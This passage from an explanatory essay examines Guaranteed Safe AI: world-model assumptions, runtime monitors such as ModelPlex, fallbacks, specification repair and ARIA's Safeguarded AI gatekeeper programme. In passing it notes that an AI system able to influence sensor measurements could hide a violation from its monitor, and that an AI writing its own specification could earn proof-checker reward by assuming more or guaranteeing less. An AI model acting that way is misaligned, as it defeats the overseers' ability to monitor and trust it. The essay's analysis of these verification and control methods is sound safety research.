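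One way to reduce P(not A) is to assume less, for example by using sets of possible human behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. A single system can combine strict models of its own sensors with much looser models of the people around it.

The corridor robot shows what this costs. Its sensor reaches 5 m and its reaction time is 0.5 s. The condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved gives the highest speed at which the robot is safe for each set of assumptions:

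| Fastest person allowed for | Weakest brakes allowed for | Highest safe speed | Time to cover 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2.3 m/s | 26 s |
| 3 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s | 41 s |
| 3 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.9 m/s | 68 s |
| 6 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.3 m/s | 200 s |
| 10 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0 | never |

Allowing for joggers and a wet floor cuts the robot's speed by more than half, which a building's owner might accept. In the last row, a person could cover the whole 5 m before the robot reacts, so the robot is safe only if it never moves.

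The corridor is an easy case because people have a known top speed. The most extreme response to a piece of advice is much harder to specify. If the set contains everything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer, the verifier would have to reject almost any useful answer, because it could lead to harm. If the set leaves out the unlikely responses, somebody has to justify leaving them out.

Supporters of the approach have suggested a conservative model for screening DNA orders. A program would compare every protein that a sequence encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the order if any pair might let a virus into a cell. This wouldn't require simulating a whole human body, but it would block some useful gene therapies. The model also covers only viral entry, so a sequence that encodes a toxin could pass. The Wi-Fi proofs had the same kind of gap. Their model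 had no variable for installing a key, so widening the range of each existing variable would not have helped.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Critics argue that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. They say that proofs are about symbols, and that the most serious AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting state of a brain or body precisely enough to use the model. Makers of spacecraft and self-driving cars prove properties of their software but can only estimate the chance of a crash.

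Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a related objection to world models: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather put that effort directly into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He still wants formal verification as one part of a portfolio.

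Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Joar Skalse, Steve Omohundro and Nora Ammann, have several replies:

- A model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes everything that can really happen.
- Engineers can design systems so that their safety is easy to verify.
- A monitor can watch for signs that the model is wrong and hand control to a backup.
- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.
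- An AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if the world is predictable enough for that, people can model it too.

Engineers' experience supports Hatfield-Dodds's view that the difficulty moves to the assumptions. In the verified distributed systems, all the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the verified protocols. But moving the difficulty can also reduce it. The remaining assumptions were specific enough for a small team to test one by one, which worked because the team could reproduce network and disk faults at will. An economist can't rerun a financial crisis, so moving the difficulty to the assumptions of an economic model may not reduce it.

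Threat modelling, like cover properties, only covers threats that somebody has thought of. The two methods work well together, since auditors could test whether the world model can produce a run in which each listed threat occurs.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that large neural networks are far too big to verify, and that a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. The argument about size doesn't affect the central proposal, in which the verifier can check what the AI system produces without analysing the network inside it. The argument about rounding is right for networks that an attacker may have altered, but it is too strong for ordinary networks, for which Murray found no false certificates at the distances people normally use.

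The reply about conservative models is sound if the builders know the limits, as they roughly do for how fast people can run. For biology and human psychology, the critics have the better argument, because the model may be unable to express the danger it omits.

The case for designing systems to be verifiable has the most evidence. seL4's developers report no functional defects in its verified code since 2009, and PocketFlow's proof was manageable because an agent has only four kinds of action. Dalrymple and colleagues mention some similarly limited targets, such as AI chips that work only in permitted places and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. A synthesizer that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the human body. Biologists still have to write the list, and the proof doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on it.

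Every safety method relies on assumptions, so critics are wrong to treat them as a special weakness of formal proofs. But this doesn't make any particular assumption likely enough to support a claim of high assurance. A company that reports test results usually claims less, so less has to be true for its claim to hold.

The last reply, that dangerous AI implies a predictable world, is weak because causing harm can take less prediction than proving safety. An AI system can cause harm with one plan that works, adjusting it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's information about the world may also be stored in a form that people can't read or audit.

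Critics expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with the models and specifications that have to come first. Progress on proofs has been fast, and Claude has proved security properties of 123 software libraries. Modelling is harder for AI systems. When researchers asked them to model existing software, their models scored only about 46 per cent for conformance to the code, even though software is much easier to inspect than a cell or a market.

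### Checking the model while the system runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to check a safety proof's assumptions while the system is running. The software derives a monitor from a verified model, together with a proof that the monitor is correct. The safety proof applies to any run that passes the monitor's checks. If a check fails, the proof no longer guarantees safety, and the monitor starts a fallback action.

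Their example is a water tank. The controller reads the water level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f, which is negative when water drains out. The tank must never exceed its maximum m, so the verified model permits only flows with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the controller runs every 0.5 s, and the pipes carry at most 1 litre per second. The monitor makes two kinds of check:

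1. **The decision.** At a level of 9.8 litres, the highest permitted flow is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 litres per second. If the controller asks for more, the monitor blocks it. The controller can therefore be unverified, or even a neural network.
2. **The physics.** At a level of 9 litres and a flow of 1 litre per second, the next reading should be 9.5 litres. If it is 9.7, water is coming in from somewhere else at 0.4 litres per second, and the model is wrong.

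Simplex, an older design, also switches from an unverified controller to a safe one. The 2019 overview *Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that ModelPlex differs by deriving its monitors from the verified model and checking the surroundings as well as the controller. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proof to the program that runs on a robot. Safety then depended on whether the physical surroundings matched the model, which the monitors checked.

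The tank example also shows how a monitor can detect a problem too late. Suppose the level is 9.9 litres and the controller sets the highest permitted flow, 0.2 litres per second, just as a leak starts adding an unexpected 0.4 litres per second. By the next reading, 0.3 litres have entered and the tank has overflowed. The designer could prevent this by setting the controller's limit at 9.8 litres. The level then can't exceed 10 litres before the next reading, and the fallback can drain 1 litre per second, which is more than the leak adds.

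But this margin works only for leaks of up to 0.4 litres per second. Mitsch and Platzer say that a fallback is provably safe only if there is a limit on how far reality departs from the model. Without one, it is just the best available effort. With the fallback, the proof therefore assumes that any leak is small, which is weaker than assuming there is no leak.

Newer monitors deal with models that involve chance. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, start from a function B that gives every state a risk score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it doesn't rise from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting state's score. When software learns B from data, the third condition may not hold in use.

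Their monitor tracks the stake of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the score will rise. After each step, it multiplies the stake by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the score and λ is the size of the bet. If the certificate is valid, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent per run.

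That alarm can also come too late. Cao and colleagues limit each bet so that the stake can't become negative, so if the score rises at every step, the stake grows by at most the same factor as the score. Suppose a robot starts with a score of 0.1 and drifts steadily into an unsafe state with a score of 1. By then the stake has grown at most tenfold, and the alarm hasn't sounded. A valid certificate with a starting score of 0.1 allows this in up to 10 per cent of runs, so one such run is weak evidence against it. Cao and colleagues point out that the monitor tests the certificate and doesn't predict accidents.

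Designers can adjust the threshold over time. In the default setting, it starts about 55 times higher than it ends, which prevents early false alarms but delays real ones. In another setting, it starts at about 37 per cent of the final value, so alarms come sooner, but the limit on false alarms rises to about 2.7 times the original. In a test on a robot controlled by a neural network, adding the monitors and a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds to each step.

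Some assumptions cannot be monitored in time, or at all. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that not every verified property is directly monitorable. A medical AI system may assume that a patient has reported every drug they take, which no sensor can check. The harm from a bad prescription may appear only years later. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give incomplete information, but a monitor still needs some measurement that would differ if the assumption were false. An AI system that can influence those measurements could hide the violation.

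*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers write down, for each assumption, the signal they monitor, how often they monitor it, what counts as a violation, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. It also warns that monitors can fail because of stale data, wrong thresholds or too many alerts.

The fallback needs the same scrutiny. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so the fallback has to bring the car to a safe state. They suggest giving it a smaller set of safety rules and weaker assumptions. The fallback should also not depend on whatever has just failed. If ice makes the main controller's braking assumption false, a fallback that stops the car with the same brakes may fail too.

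A monitor and fallback improve the bound on harm by reducing the second term:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A) × (p + q).

Here p is the probability that the monitor misses the failure or reacts too late, and q is the probability that the fallback doesn't prevent harm after a timely alarm. When p is 10 per cent, q is 5 per cent and the assumptions have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the second term falls from 1 per cent to 0.15 per cent. Testers have to estimate p and q under conditions in which the assumptions fail, because a fallback that works on a dry road may not work on ice. The first term also has to include any harm from false alarms.

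Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a limited time, after which it stops unless somebody verifies it again. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at each step, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is about 99 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a thousand steps. But a hundred periods of ten steps are no safer than one period of a thousand unless somebody checks the model between periods.

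### Repairing a specification after a violation

After a violation, the engineers need a new specification, since the old proof no longer covers what they have seen. Georgescu et al. study this for synthesized controllers. Their example is an arbiter that shares a bus between two components. It must eventually grant every request, never grant both components access at once, and never grant access while a user has switched it off. No controller can do all this if the user switches the arbiter off forever, so the specification assumes that the arbiter is always on.

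One day the user switches it off. An earlier repair method deletes the false assumption and also the rule against granting access while off. The new arbiter ignores the switch, which is a bad outcome for whoever wanted to use it. Georgescu et al. describe two ways to weaken the assumption and keep every guarantee:

- G((grant₁ ∨ grant₂) → on): the arbiter is on whenever it grants access to a component.
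- G F on: the arbiter may go off, but it always comes back on eventually.

The second repair works because the arbiter can wait until it is on and then grant requests in turn. The first has a fault like the one in the door game. Suppose the user switches the arbiter off forever and a component keeps requesting access. As long as the arbiter grants nothing, the assumption is true and the request goes unanswered. The arbiter can satisfy A → G only by granting access while it is off, which makes the assumption false. A repair can therefore leave every guarantee in the specification and still produce a controller that violates them, so engineers should repeat the well-separation test after each repair.

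Georgescu et al.'s algorithm learns many possible repairs and ranks them, favoring those close to the original. In all five case studies, it found repairs that kept every original guarantee and changed only the assumptions. A new assumption that fits the observed violation may still be false. For example, the user may never switch the arbiter back on. The paper warns that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, even if those assumptions describe the environment badly.

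The equivalent repair for a world model would be to add the observed behaviour to the set of possibilities and run the verifier again. The AI system might then no longer be allowed to do some of its work, as the corridor robot lost speed, so its operators would have a reason to prefer the smallest change that restores the proof.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which ends in late 2027. Under its first thesis, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement to use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's proposals before they take effect.

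The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had planned to pay a team to train specialized AI for writing models and proofs, but he now expected most of those abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition for that funding shortly before applications closed and decided to spend more on tools that any AI system could use. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

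He also argues that proof checkers give AI systems better feedback during training than ordinary tests do, because a proof has to cover all cases and is much harder to cheat. This is true of the steps in a proof, but an AI system that also writes the specification can still earn the reward by assuming more or guaranteeing less.

In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann set out the second thesis as the programme's new director. Ammann confirms that £18 million has moved from training AI models to building tools. International agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, Ammann says, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. As evidence that this can work, Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter.

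The record supports the choice of cybersecurity, because protocols and processors have written definitions and testers can reproduce many of their failures on demand. Extending the method to power grids, medical devices, epidemics and the economy is still a goal of the thesis, but proofs there would depend much more on measurements and predictions.

The thesis is much less developed on whether a model is true than on how to write models and check proofs. Ammann recognizes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit. The programme funds tools that would show auditors hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Its goals also include monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. But none of its four areas of tool development is mainly about testing models against reality,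 and the thesis doesn't specify how much evidence a model needs before anyone relies on it.

Critics had also asked how a user could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann lists this as an open challenge and expects solving it to take more work on supply-chain security and related fields.

For scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, the thesis suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could usefully reveal that two parts of an epidemic model assume different infection rates, much as a contradiction test exposed the courier in the corridor. But if both parts use the same wrong rate, the model is consistent and its forecast is still wrong. Only data from a real outbreak could reveal the mistake.
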